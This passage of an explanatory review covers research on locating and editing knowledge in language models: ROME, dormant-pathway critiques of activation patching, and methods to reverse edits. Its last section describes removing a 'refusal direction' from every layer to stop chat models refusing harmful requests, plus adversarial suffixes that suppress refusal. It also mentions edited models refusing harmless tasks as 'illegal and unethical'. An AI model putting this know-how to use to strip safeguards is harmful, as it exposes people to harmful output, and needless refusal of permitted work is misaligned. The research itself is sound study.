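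The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities the model assigns to prewritten answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have a special role in what the model "knows" even if they have none in controlling what it writes, but don't consider this result rigorous evidence.

The random edits were also not fully confined to a single head. The formula restricts each edit to writing through one head, but the vector a can respond to the output of every head in that layer. An edit at a random head could therefore use information about truthfulness from other heads. The experiment shows that the edit can work through many different heads, but not that each of those heads carries the information itself.

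### Finding a mechanism or creating one

Another reply is that optimisation may have created a new mechanism at the random heads instead of finding an existing one. Training used 6,560 pairs of answers and could adjust about 4,000 numbers even when the edit was limited to one head. If so, the experiment shows how adaptable the heads are but gives little evidence of what they did before the edit.

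The objection that an optimised edit at a random place may create a new mechanism is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for ROME. ROME optimises its value vector until the model gives the new answer, so its success at the traced layer could also come from creating a mechanism. If that possibility is a reason to dismiss edits at random places, ROME's success doesn't confirm that the fact was stored at the traced layer.

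Simple steering is less open to this objection because its vector comes from the model's own activations. But Wang and Veitch point out that the same activations were used to choose the heads, which biases the comparison in favour of those heads. Simple steering may also miss usable heads, whereas optimisation may make almost any head usable.

In the blog version of their paper, Wang and Veitch distinguish several standards for localisation. The weakest amounts to controllability, which any successful edit meets. The strictest requires showing that the location is unique, or at least necessary, which it would have to be for someone to monitor truthfulness by watching a few attention heads. Useful standards may exist in between, but they see none that a location could meet if it does no better than a random alternative.

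This example shows that a successful edit alone doesn't establish localisation. But it covers only one behaviour in one model, and 19 of the 24 single heads did not match full tuning, so it doesn't show that every behaviour is equally easy to control from anywhere in a model.

### Confining training to part of the model

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, found that what a model learns can depend a good deal on which layers are trained. They trained LoRA matrices in Llama 3.1 8B on five kinds of task, in either eight early, middle or late layers or all 32. For each task, they first chose an amount of training that worked well with all layers trainable.

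The tasks included learning that "daxel" means bird, that an invented country's capital is Lumo, and that the model should ask for a recipient before drafting an email if none is given. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on direct and reworded questions, followed by the percentage on questions that apply the lesson more broadly.

| Kind of learning | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | All layers |
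|---|---|---|---|---|
| New word | 97.2 / 40.6 | 86.4 / 50.7 | 76.3 / 55.0 | 99.7 / 84.9 |
| New fact | 32.4 / 20.4 | 38.0 / 35.3 | 52.1 / 63.1 | 89.6 / 82.0 |
| Behavioural rule | 84.1 / 88.2 | 88.0 / 90.4 | 93.1 / 87.6 | 94.0 / 94.2 |
| Cause and effect | 93.5 / 55.1 | 98.5 / 68.0 | 96.3 / 58.7 | 100.0 / 80.2 |
| Procedure | 74.9 / 33.8 | 75.6 / 62.4 | 60.0 / 58.7 | 82.7 / 68.7 |

New words were easiest to learn in the early layers. For new facts, the late layers worked best among the edits confined to particular layers. For behavioural rules, late layers were best for learning the required action, but middle layers were better for learning when to withhold it, with 85.8% correct on those cases compared with 64.2% for late layers.

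Training all the layers also changes more weights, so Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the comparison with roughly equal numbers of adjustable weights for each option. The main patterns largely remained. They then tested four other model families, and late layers were better than early ones for applying new facts in all five. But the choice of model explained more of the variation in the results (34.2%) than the kind of learning tested (25.0%), so the patterns don't apply uniformly to all transformers.

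The study supports a link between depth and the kind of thing a model is learning, but it doesn't show that edits to a particular fact work best where the model holds that fact, which is the link Hase and colleagues looked for. Ramnauth and Scassellati caution that their results don't imply isolated modules.

The model had no earlier record of the invented countries, so the late layers' advantage can't come from having stored the old answer. Some depths are better places to add a fact by a given method. The middle-layer peak in ROME's sweep over layers could have a similar cause. LoRA works better in late layers, which suggests that the best depth depends partly on the method.

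## How an edit can work through an unused pathway

An optimised edit may create a mechanism where it is applied instead of finding an existing one. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe one way this can happen in an MLP layer. An intervention can pick up a difference between two inputs that the rest of the network ignores and turn it into an output the layer doesn't normally produce. They demonstrate this first with temporary changes to a model's activations and then with ROME.

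### Patching along one direction

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Causal tracing is one form of it. A researcher might run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replace one component's activation with its value from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now outputs "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

Patching along a direction copies less. If x is the activation in the current run, x′ is the activation in the other run and v is a vector of length one, the patched activation is

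x + v(vᵀx′ − vᵀx)

Everything at right angles to v keeps its current value. For the patch to change the answer, the two inputs must differ along v, and later computation must respond to changes along v. When a patch works, it is natural to conclude that v carries the information. But v can also be the sum of two directions that each meet only one of the conditions:

- A **causally disconnected** direction has no effect on the output, whatever value the activation takes along it. Inputs can still differ along it.
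- A **dormant** direction has almost the same value for all normal inputs, so patching along it does nothing. Other values would change the output.

When a researcher patches along the sum, the difference between the inputs along the disconnected part determines the size of the change. The patch also moves the activation along the dormant part, which changes the output.

### A three-unit example

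Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that multiplies a number x by w₁ = (1, 0, 1) to get three hidden units, then takes their dot product with w₂ = (0, 2, 1) to produce the output. The hidden units are (x, 0, x) and the output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x, so the network copies its input. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant because it is zero for every input, although its output weight is 2. The third carries the input to the output.

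Suppose the current input is 1 and the researcher patches from a run with input 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The two runs have the values 1/√2 and 5/√2 along (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch adds (2, 2, 0), which is the difference, 4/√2, times the direction. The output rises to 5, as it would if the researcher had patched the third unit, but the third unit still holds 1. The extra 4 comes through the second unit, which no input to this network can activate.

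Patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers the output by 4. When the researcher copies the whole state, these two effects cancel and the second unit stays at zero. An equal mixture of disconnected and dormant parts has the largest effect. If α is the angle between v and the disconnected direction, the change along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees.

### Why an MLP layer has room for this

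In GPT-2 Small, the down-projection of each MLP layer turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs. Its rank is at most 768, so its null space, the set of directions it maps to zero, has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. The share is the same in GPT-2 XL, at least 4,800 of 6,400 dimensions, because the MLP layers in both models have four times as many activations as outputs. Later layers receive the activations only through the down-projection, so every direction in its null space is causally disconnected from the model's output.

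The activations still vary along those directions. Makelov and colleagues found that if the residual stream separates two kinds of input, the activations after the nonlinearity usually separate them too, even within the null space. Directions that could change the output are also easy to find. The down-projection has full rank, so for any direction in the residual stream, some pattern of activations would make the layer add a vector in that direction.

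They therefore expect such pathways to be common. Whenever one part of a model sends information to a later part through the residual stream, the MLP layers in between probably contain a direction that seems to carry that information, whatever those layers normally do.

### Switching facts in GPT-2 XL

To test this on facts, Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly, covering eight relations. Each pair applies one relation to two subjects, as with the locations of two landmarks. They then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to search for directions in the MLP activations. DAS uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching produces a chosen answer. They patched from the last token of one subject to the last token of the other.

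Patching along the learned direction often made the model give the other subject's answer. This effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction in the null space. That part closely resembled the difference between the two subjects' activations, as their account predicts for the disconnected half of the mixture.

They also copied the layer's whole MLP activation from the other subject, which had almost no effect on the model's preference between the two answers. That activation includes everything the layer computes about the other subject, so if the learned direction carried the fact in normal operation, copying all of it should have transferred the fact too. This shows that the patch along the learned direction was not simply passing on what the layer normally contributes. The layer could still hold part of the fact, because copying one layer would also do little if the model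 builds up a fact over many MLP layers, as the tracing results suggest.

### From patches to ROME edits

ROME adds a(bᵀx) to the output of the down-projection W. An intervention on the activations can have nearly the same effect. Suppose it replaces every activation x with x − v(vᵀx), where v can have any length. The layer's output becomes

W(x − v(vᵀx)) = Wx − Wv(vᵀx)

This is exactly what a rank-one edit would produce with −Wv as its column vector and vᵀ as its row vector. To imitate a particular ROME edit, Makelov and colleagues need Wv to point along a, and vᵀx to track bᵀx apart from its sign. The vectors that meet the first requirement have the form

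v = αW⁺a + u

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, so W⁺a is the shortest activation vector for which the layer outputs a. The number α sets the scale, and u can be any vector in the null space of W. Because W maps u to zero, u does not change the direction the intervention adds. It affects only which inputs trigger the intervention and how strongly, so the researchers can choose u to match b. They allowed v to have any length because ordinary patches, with v of length one, were too weak to match ROME.

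For edits from CounterFact, the imitation was close in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL. Its rewrite scores and overall disturbance to the layer were similar to ROME's, and v was well aligned with b. But when Makelov and colleagues removed u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001, so the intervention had almost no effect.

The remaining part of v still makes the layer write along a, but the subject barely triggers this output. The full edit therefore responded to the subject almost entirely through features of the activation that the original W discards. W can't have used those features to look up any entry it held for the Space Needle before the edit.

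ROME's edit could work without the null space. An editor could choose a b that responds only to features W already uses, and the edited matrix would still return the target value for the key. But ROME computes b from the key and the covariance of the activations, regardless of which features W uses.

This would explain Hase and colleagues' finding that ROME succeeds in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. Any MLP layer after the model has recognised the subject and before attention copies information away from the subject's tokens should have a usable pathway, whether or not it stores the fact. A layer that does store the fact also has a null space, so the account predicts that edits will succeed there too.

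The equivalence also works in the other direction. For any patch along v from x′ into x, a rank-one edit gives the layer the same output at that token if

a = Wv(vᵀx′ − vᵀx) and bᵀx = 1

Unlike the patch, the edit is permanent and acts at every token. But when Makelov and colleagues replaced their fact patches with such edits, the model's predictions were nearly the same as with the patches.

The evidence for the equivalence has gaps. The close match begins just after layer 18, the layer Meng and colleagues edited in GPT-2 XL. The comparison also used only rewrite scores and the total disturbance to the layer, and did not test whether related facts changed. Makelov and colleagues don't consider it a fault for an edit to use a dormant pathway, since edits are meant to change the model. They object only to treating an edit's success as evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

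### A direction that keeps its effect

Makelov and colleagues also report a case in which patching found a direction that the model does seem to use. In one test sentence, Mary and John go shopping, John hands some milk to someone, and the model must name that person. GPT-2 Small can give the correct answer, "Mary", which is the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 and 10 use this signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

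Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the MLP's activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, and measured the percentage by which this reduced the model's preference for the right name. This preference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, where logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

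| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its null-space part is removed, while the residual-stream direction keeps about nine tenths of its effect in a similar test. The tests differ slightly. Together, the later components respond to every direction in the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues had to use the directions that have no effect on the three heads that pick the name. As with the MLP's null space, these make up three quarters of the available dimensions, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

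Other checks support the residual-stream result. The learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those heads' attention is most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for unrelated directions. The heads in layers 7 and 8 that send the signal also write along the learned direction. By contrast, when the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction there, and its effect was even larger than the original's. The MLP result therefore depends more on the layer's position than on what it has learned.

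Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token must pass through the residual stream, whereas an MLP layer is a side branch that information can bypass. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for directions in the residual stream and checking them by other means. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice. Its method also chooses subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, rather than those with the largest patching effect.

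A direction that passes the null-space test can still have a partly unnatural effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, point out that the residual-stream direction has a larger effect than copying the whole residual stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. They prove that, to a linear approximation, the effects of patching along perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the three-unit network, where this is exact, the sum is 4 − 4 + 4 = 4. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction. In their own experiments with DAS, most of the excess disappeared when they stopped rewarding larger effects and trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state.

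Comparing effect sizes would not expose every unused pathway. In the three-unit network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the misleading cases "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that such directions will be common in MLP layers, but think they reflect how networks spread information over many units. They would consider a well-supported example interesting evidence of latent causal structure.

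Their main technical objection is that the null-space test can reject a direction that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the third unit plainly carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a component in the null space of w₂. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shorter vector has only 20% of the original effect.

The same calculation gives the combined direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 a score of 40%, so the test ranks the unused route above the real one. These figures depend on not rescaling the shortened vectors to length one, which the patching formula assumes. After rescaling, both directions keep their full effect. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the test harsher, but here it makes the test more lenient. The network has only one output, and therefore only one direction outside the null space, so the test can't tell the two directions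 apart. Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in this example, but the failure is partly due to the network's size. By comparison, GPT-2 Small's down-projection has 768 dimensions outside its null space.

The MLP result also has support beyond the null-space test. Copying the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching along the learned direction removed nearly half of that preference.

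Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. In the name task, patching along the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, which they regard as a null result. They note that a relative measure can exaggerate a small effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, about half of the preference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure in their original paper, arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, so it is significant if patching a single layer removes nearly half of a large preference.

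The objection to the fact experiments is that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may only produce the answer it was trained to produce. This is a good reason not to treat the direction as an explanation of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. But ROME also fits its value to one fact at a time, so the objection does not support the claim that a successful ROME edit reveals where a fact was stored.

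Neither objection applies to both experiments. The fact patches did change the model's answers, and the name-task directions worked on names and sentence templates that were not in the training data.

A deeper disagreement is about what counts as an unused pathway. Describing the three hidden units with rotated axes leaves the network's function unchanged but makes (1, 1, 0)/√2 the axis that carries the input. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same network can have several valid descriptions. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small example, but argue that a similar redescription of a transformer would have to mix MLP activations with the residual stream, even though different components seem to do different jobs. They also think it unlikely that the MLP carries two real signals that normally cancel, because strong signals would have to cancel so exactly in so many layers.

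Some of the disagreement is about words, and Atticus Geiger has contributed to both sides, as a co-author of the reply and of the ICLR 2024 version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. For ROME, what to call the pathway matters less than whether the unedited model used it. A pathway that no normal input activates may be a real property of the network, but it can't be how the model produced its old answer.

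### Why residual-stream edits are less exposed

None of these experiments involved refusal, but we can reasonably infer that the argument counts more heavily against ROME than against weight orthogonalisation. ROME works inside an MLP layer, which has a large null space, and optimises a value until the model gives the new answer. Weight orthogonalisation acts on the residual stream, which has far fewer disconnected directions. The refusal direction is also calculated as a difference between two averages, rather than by searching for the largest effect.

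Tanyel and Ayvaz offer some support for the second point. If all pairs of inputs differ along a single direction and their class determines the answer, patching along the difference between the class averages has the same effect as copying the whole state, again to a linear approximation. They caution that they tested patching, not removing directions.

Removing a direction can produce a similar illusion. In the three-unit network, removing (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the hidden units (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 2(−x/2) + x = 0 for every input. Removing the third unit has the same effect. A researcher could easily conclude that the network relies on this direction, even though the third unit still carries the original signal and the dormant second unit is cancelling it.

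Adding a difference between averages can also activate an unused pathway. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. When they added the difference between the class averages to one input, the network switched its answer to the other class, but only because the addition activated a hidden unit that is inactive for normal inputs of both classes. In a larger version of the network, the same change produced the intended class in one context and an unrelated third class in another, so testing in a single context could miss the problem.

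## Whether the old fact survives inside the edited model

After a ROME edit, anyone who kept a and b could subtract abᵀ and restore the original model exactly. It is less clear whether the edited model can still produce the old answer without them. If the edited layer, which now returns v∗ for the subject, had been the model's only source for the fact, later layers could not recover the old answer.

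Holmov and colleagues tested this by looking for a single change to the weights that would undo many different edits.

### One mask for thousands of edits

The change is a binary mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights where the mask has a one and sets the others to zero. The training goes like this:

1. Make 3,000 separate ROME edits, covering ten kinds of CounterFact relation, and save the edited matrix from each.
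2. For each prompt, put the matching edited matrix into the model and multiply it by the shared mask.
3. Adjust only the mask, so that the old answer becomes more probable than the new one and the model's predictions stay close to those of the unedited model. A penalty applies if the mask prunes more than a tenth of the weights.

Holmov and colleagues then tried the finished mask on 1,700 other edits from the same relations.

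| Model | Weights pruned in the edited layer | Old answer beats the new one | Original top answer returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |

Without the mask, the edited models ranked the old answer above the new one in at most 1.7% of cases. Masks for MEMIT edits did about as well, with the old answer ranked higher in 70% to 78% of unseen cases. On ten relations not used in training, the ROME mask still reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama 3.2.

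A perfect reversal would score roughly 78% in the third column, because the unedited GPT-2 XL already preferred the false answer about 22% of the time in Meng and colleagues' tests. The mask scored slightly higher, at 82%. This may be because the two samples differ, but the mask's training also rewards the true answer even where the unedited model didn't favour it. The last column measures restoration better, although the "original top answer" is whatever the unedited model ranked first, which may not be the true fact.

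### Overattention

To find out how the edits work, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer adds to an answer's logit. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate vector to see which tokens it favours. They propose the following mechanism:

1. The edited MLP layer writes an oversized signal for the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, its average contribution rises from 0.13 to 4.55, a factor of 35.
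2. Later attention layers respond disproportionately to this signal, and their contributions to the new answer jump. In Llama 3.2 the signal at the edited layer is only modestly larger, and the jump comes in layers 19 to 21.
3. Later MLP layers contribute in broadly similar ways to the old and new answers. Holmov and colleagues infer that these layers go on processing the old fact.
4. The attention contributions outweigh the rest, so the model gives the new answer.

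They call this overattention. The mask removes the spike at GPT-2 XL's edited layer and greatly reduces the later attention contributions, while the later MLP contributions stay close to those of the unedited model.

The oversized signal is well supported, at least in GPT-2 XL, and makes sense because ROME's search for v∗ pushes the new answer's probability so high. The true answers in this test had an average probability of 4.5% before editing, compared with 87% for the new answers afterwards.

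The evidence for overattention itself is weaker. Attention has to carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt for ordinary facts as well as edited ones. If the signal at the subject's position is much stronger, attention will copy more of it even if the weight on that position stays the same. Measuring what attention layers write therefore can't distinguish a higher attention weight from a stronger signal. Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work, though, that found excessive attention weights on edited subjects.

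The Llama results are also hard to interpret. The new answer's average probability after editing was only about 0.0002, far too low for an answer the model would normally give, so the test may have measured the wrong token.

### What the mask removes

Setting a weight to zero deletes the original weight along with anything the edit added to it. In GPT-2 XL, the edit's change to the matrix had an average size of 18.47, but only 1.85 at the positions the mask prunes. If these are norms, as their size suggests, the pruned tenth of the matrix contains about 1% of the edit's squared norm. Most of the edit remains after masking, so much of the mask's effect probably comes from deleting original weights.

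Two other results support this. Holmov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, pruning the largest weights in the edited matrix. Setting those weights to zero reversed far more edits than restoring their original values. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, applied masks trained by the same method to unedited models. In GPT-2 XL, the share of correct answers fell from 21.7% to between 4.4% and 14.3%, depending on which editing method the mask was trained to reverse. So in this model, at least, the masks do more than reverse edits. In Llama 3 8B, the share fell by at most about four percentage points.

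Since the training rewards old answers, the mask might be creating them instead of uncovering them. It can't have memorised the answers for subjects it never saw, but it could have learned to favour common answers, because the 3,000 training facts share only 236 true answers. That would help much less with unseen relations, where the mask still worked in most cases, so the information about the old answer must come largely from the model.

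That does not show where in the model the old answer comes from. The masked matrix might return something close to its old output for the subject, or the mask might only weaken the new signal, so that other layers supply the old answer. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because causal tracing suggested that recall builds up over many MLP layers. If it is right, the model would still recover the old answer even if the edit had overwritten the edited layer's share of the fact.

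The mask also interferes with new edits. When Holmov and colleagues kept it in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits need the pruned weights. But even the most heavily pruned output dimension keeps about a quarter of its weights, and adjusting those is mathematically enough to reach v∗. The result therefore supports a weaker claim, that ROME's usual update often fails when the mask is active. It would also help to know how much a random mask of the same size lowers success.

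Both methods in the study search for their target vectors in much the same way, so a weakness they share may come from that search. It may not apply to every editing method.

### Finding and removing an edit from the weights alone

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a way to undo ROME edits without training or knowledge of the edited fact. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered from largest to smallest. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to a weight matrix. If the added matrix is large enough, it should appear among the first few terms of the sum, and deleting those terms should remove the edit.

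In GPT-2 XL the largest term nearly matched the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the edit was spread over several terms. The table shows what happened to 310 edits in each model when the researchers deleted the largest terms.

| Model | Original output returns, 1 term deleted | Original output returns, 15 terms deleted | New answer remains, 15 terms deleted |
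|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 93.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 78.7% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.9% | 62.6% | 24.5% |

Llama 3 did about as well on six language tasks after the reversal as it had with the edit in place.

The researchers could also recover the new answer from the edited matrix. They placed the matrix in the model, gave the model five meaningless tokens instead of a prompt, and trained other weights in the same layer so that the model would output the edit's new answer. After training on 600 edited matrices, the method recovered the new answer for unseen edits with 99.4% accuracy in GPT-2 XL and 91.2% in Qwen2.5. On relations that were not in the training data, accuracy was at least 87% in all four models. The researchers attribute this accuracy mainly to overfitting in the edit, which makes the new answer far more probable than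 necessary. This agrees with the oversized signal in the mask study.

Several edits in one matrix can also be separated. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 ROME edits to a model and tried to reverse 50 of them. They trained gates that shrink individual entries within the largest terms. In GPT-2 XL, the model's next word matched the unedited model's for 96% of the reversed facts, and 74% of the other edits kept their effect. In Llama 3 8B the figures were 76% and 84%. Deleting the largest terms outright in GPT-2 XL reversed 95% but left only 21% of the other edits working.

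These results are strong evidence against the idea that ROME rewrites a fact in place. ROME adds the new association to the old matrix as a removable piece, and the rest of the matrix still works. However, the algebra alone would lead us to expect this from any large rank-one addition, including one made in a layer that never held the fact, so the reversals provide little evidence about where the old fact was.

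### Prompts that bring the old answer back

If an edit only suppresses the old fact, some prompts might still bring it back. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found prompts that do this and named the problem "superficial editing". In their example, an edited model correctly names the new US president, but names Biden again when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

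Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of opening text: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, ROME edits had an efficacy of 100%, but the old answer came back in 55% of cases with the summary, 62% with the repeated answer and 38% with the question. The tests used only prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit by ROME or one of two other methods, so these rates don't show how often edits fail in general.

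They then traced where the old answer enters. At the subject's last token, the added text weakened the new answer in the early layers, but the old answer didn't overtake it there. The old answer took the lead at the end of the prompt, where certain attention heads in later layers wrote it into the residual stream. Switching off those heads in Llama 3 lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%, so the heads account for part of the effect.

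All three kinds of opening text contain the old answer, so the heads may be copying it from the prompt. A useful control would be to name a third, equally wrong answer instead. If the model gave that answer as often as it gives the old one, the reversions would not be evidence that the old fact survived.

This also explains how late attention can promote the new answer in Holmov and colleagues' study and the old one here. In both studies it copies information from earlier in the prompt, but the prompts differ.

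In their main experiment, Baser and colleagues used 1,000 edited facts to train 16 vectors that go in front of any prompt, then tested them on 1,000 other edited facts. The same vectors precede every question, so they can't contain the answers to the test facts. Averaged over three models and five editing methods, the edited model's top answer matched the unedited model's in 80% of cases. When the prefix was made of ordinary text tokens instead, the match rate was 49%. The editing methods included MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME.

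The prefix seems to work mostly by keeping the edit from triggering. In MEMIT-edited models, it changed the subject's key so much that the edit added 64% to 87% less to the edited layers' output. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reduction was about as large for facts that didn't come back. The prefix also raised the share of correct answers in unedited models from 36% to 55% on average, so part of its effect may be that it helps models answer factual prompts in general. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer does not prove that the old knowledge is intact in any particular place.

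### Edits under later training

Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits made with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and the older method MEND survive this. They trained edited models on common-sense reasoning or multi-step questions unrelated to the edited facts.

Fine-tuning weakened most edits, by widely varying amounts. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 on zsRE questions, LoRA fine-tuning cut the success rate from 93% to 50%. For 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the rate fell from 99% to 85%. In a few cases the rate rose slightly. These losses would mean that edits are unusually fragile only if facts from the model's original training survived the same fine-tuning better.

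If an edit only suppressed the old fact, removing the edit should bring the old answer back. Fine-tuning sometimes did restore it, as when a model edited to say that the television show *Savdhaan India* came from Poland answered "India" again. But after an edit moved the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, the fine-tuned model answered "London". Cheng and colleagues observe that models often settle on a more common word of the same kind. The "London" answer shows that a model can lose the new answer without recovering the old one. It doesn't prove that the edit destroyed "Paris", because fine-tuning changes much besides the edit.

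An edit can also fail when the edited weights stay the same. Llama 2 gave the new answer for 96% of 100 AlphaEdit edits before fine-tuning and 98% after fine-tuning of every layer. The figure was only 66% when Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned just the edited layers, and 72% when they fine-tuned just the other layers. They suggest that training fewer layers changes each of them more. Changing the other layers can damage an edit because AlphaEdit computes the new value to suit those layers as they were before fine-tuning. An inserted fact therefore depends on much more of the network than the weights that hold it.

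### How far suppression is established

For ROME, "suppressed, not overwritten" is a good description of the model as a whole. The shared mask and the deletion of singular terms both restore most of the old outputs without using information about the tested facts. Neither could do this if the edit had destroyed the model's only record of those facts. Both methods leave a sizeable minority of facts unrecovered, especially in Qwen2.5. The edit may have erased these facts, or they may remain in the model in a form the methods missed.

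However, suppression explains less than Holmov and colleagues suggest. They say suppression is why edits fail to carry over to related facts, but the model did not give the old answer in most of the failures that Cohen and colleagues examined.

It is unclear whether the edited layer itself still holds the old fact. One test would be to compare the masked matrix's output for the subject with the original matrix's output. If the two are similar, the layer's contribution has survived. If they differ and the old answer still returns, other layers are supplying it, and the fact was never stored in the edited layer alone.

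## Removing one direction from every layer to stop refusals

Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding the refusal direction in 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. To find the direction in each model, they subtracted the average residual stream activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones.

The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction at every layer largely stopped these refusals. Adding the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests made them start refusing those. Besides the warning about yoga, Gemma 7B declined to list some present continuous verbs because this would be "illegal and unethical".

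A response counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and a second model judged whether it was harmful. A response can be neither a refusal nor harmful. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, an edited Llama 3 70B explained that the Earth is round.

### Why testing both ways helps

Removing the direction and adding it provide stronger evidence together than either does alone. Removal might stop refusals only because it damages the model, but damage wouldn't explain why adding the same direction to an undamaged model makes it refuse. Adding the direction might produce refusals by a route the model doesn't normally use, but in that case removing it wouldn't normally stop refusals, although the three-unit network showed that exceptions are possible.

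It's also unlikely that removing a random direction would stop refusals. Llama 3 8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction contains on average about 0.02% of the stream's squared length.

Arditi and colleagues chose the direction partly for its effects on refusal, which favoured the result somewhat. But they measured those effects on different requests from the ones used to test the result, and they derived the direction from the model's own activations.

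Another of their experiments required no edit. Adversarial suffixes are near-gibberish strings that stop a model from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. In Qwen 1.8B, harmful requests normally pushed the stream strongly along the refusal direction, and adding a random string of the same length made little difference. With an adversarial suffix, the push fell to about the level seen for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This is good evidence that the direction mediates refusal, because activation along it rose and fell with refusal in an unedited model, but it comes from one suffix in one small model.

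### "Necessary and sufficient"

Arditi and colleagues call the direction "necessary" for refusal in the sense that the models rarely refused harmful requests after the edit removed it. They call it "sufficient" in the sense that adding it to the activations on a harmless request was enough to produce a refusal, provided the rest of the network was working normally.

Llama 2 models running with their default system prompt are a clear exception to the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. The edit was much less effective in Llama 2 models with this prompt, but Qwen models' default prompt made little difference. Llama 2's prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The wording alone doesn't explain the difference, though, because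 giving Llama 2's prompt to edited Qwen models also changed little.

The algebra guarantees that the edit leaves nothing along the refusal direction at any layer, so Llama 2's system prompt must affect the edited model through other directions. The model may be following an instruction to be careful as it would follow any other instruction. The test counted harmful answers, so some of the remaining responses may have been harmless evasions rather than refusals. In either case, Llama 2 can avoid a harmful answer without using the refusal direction, so the edit removes only part of what can make it decline.

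Whether the direction is necessary for refusal also depends on the kind of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found that after the direction for safety refusals was removed, models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

### Side effects

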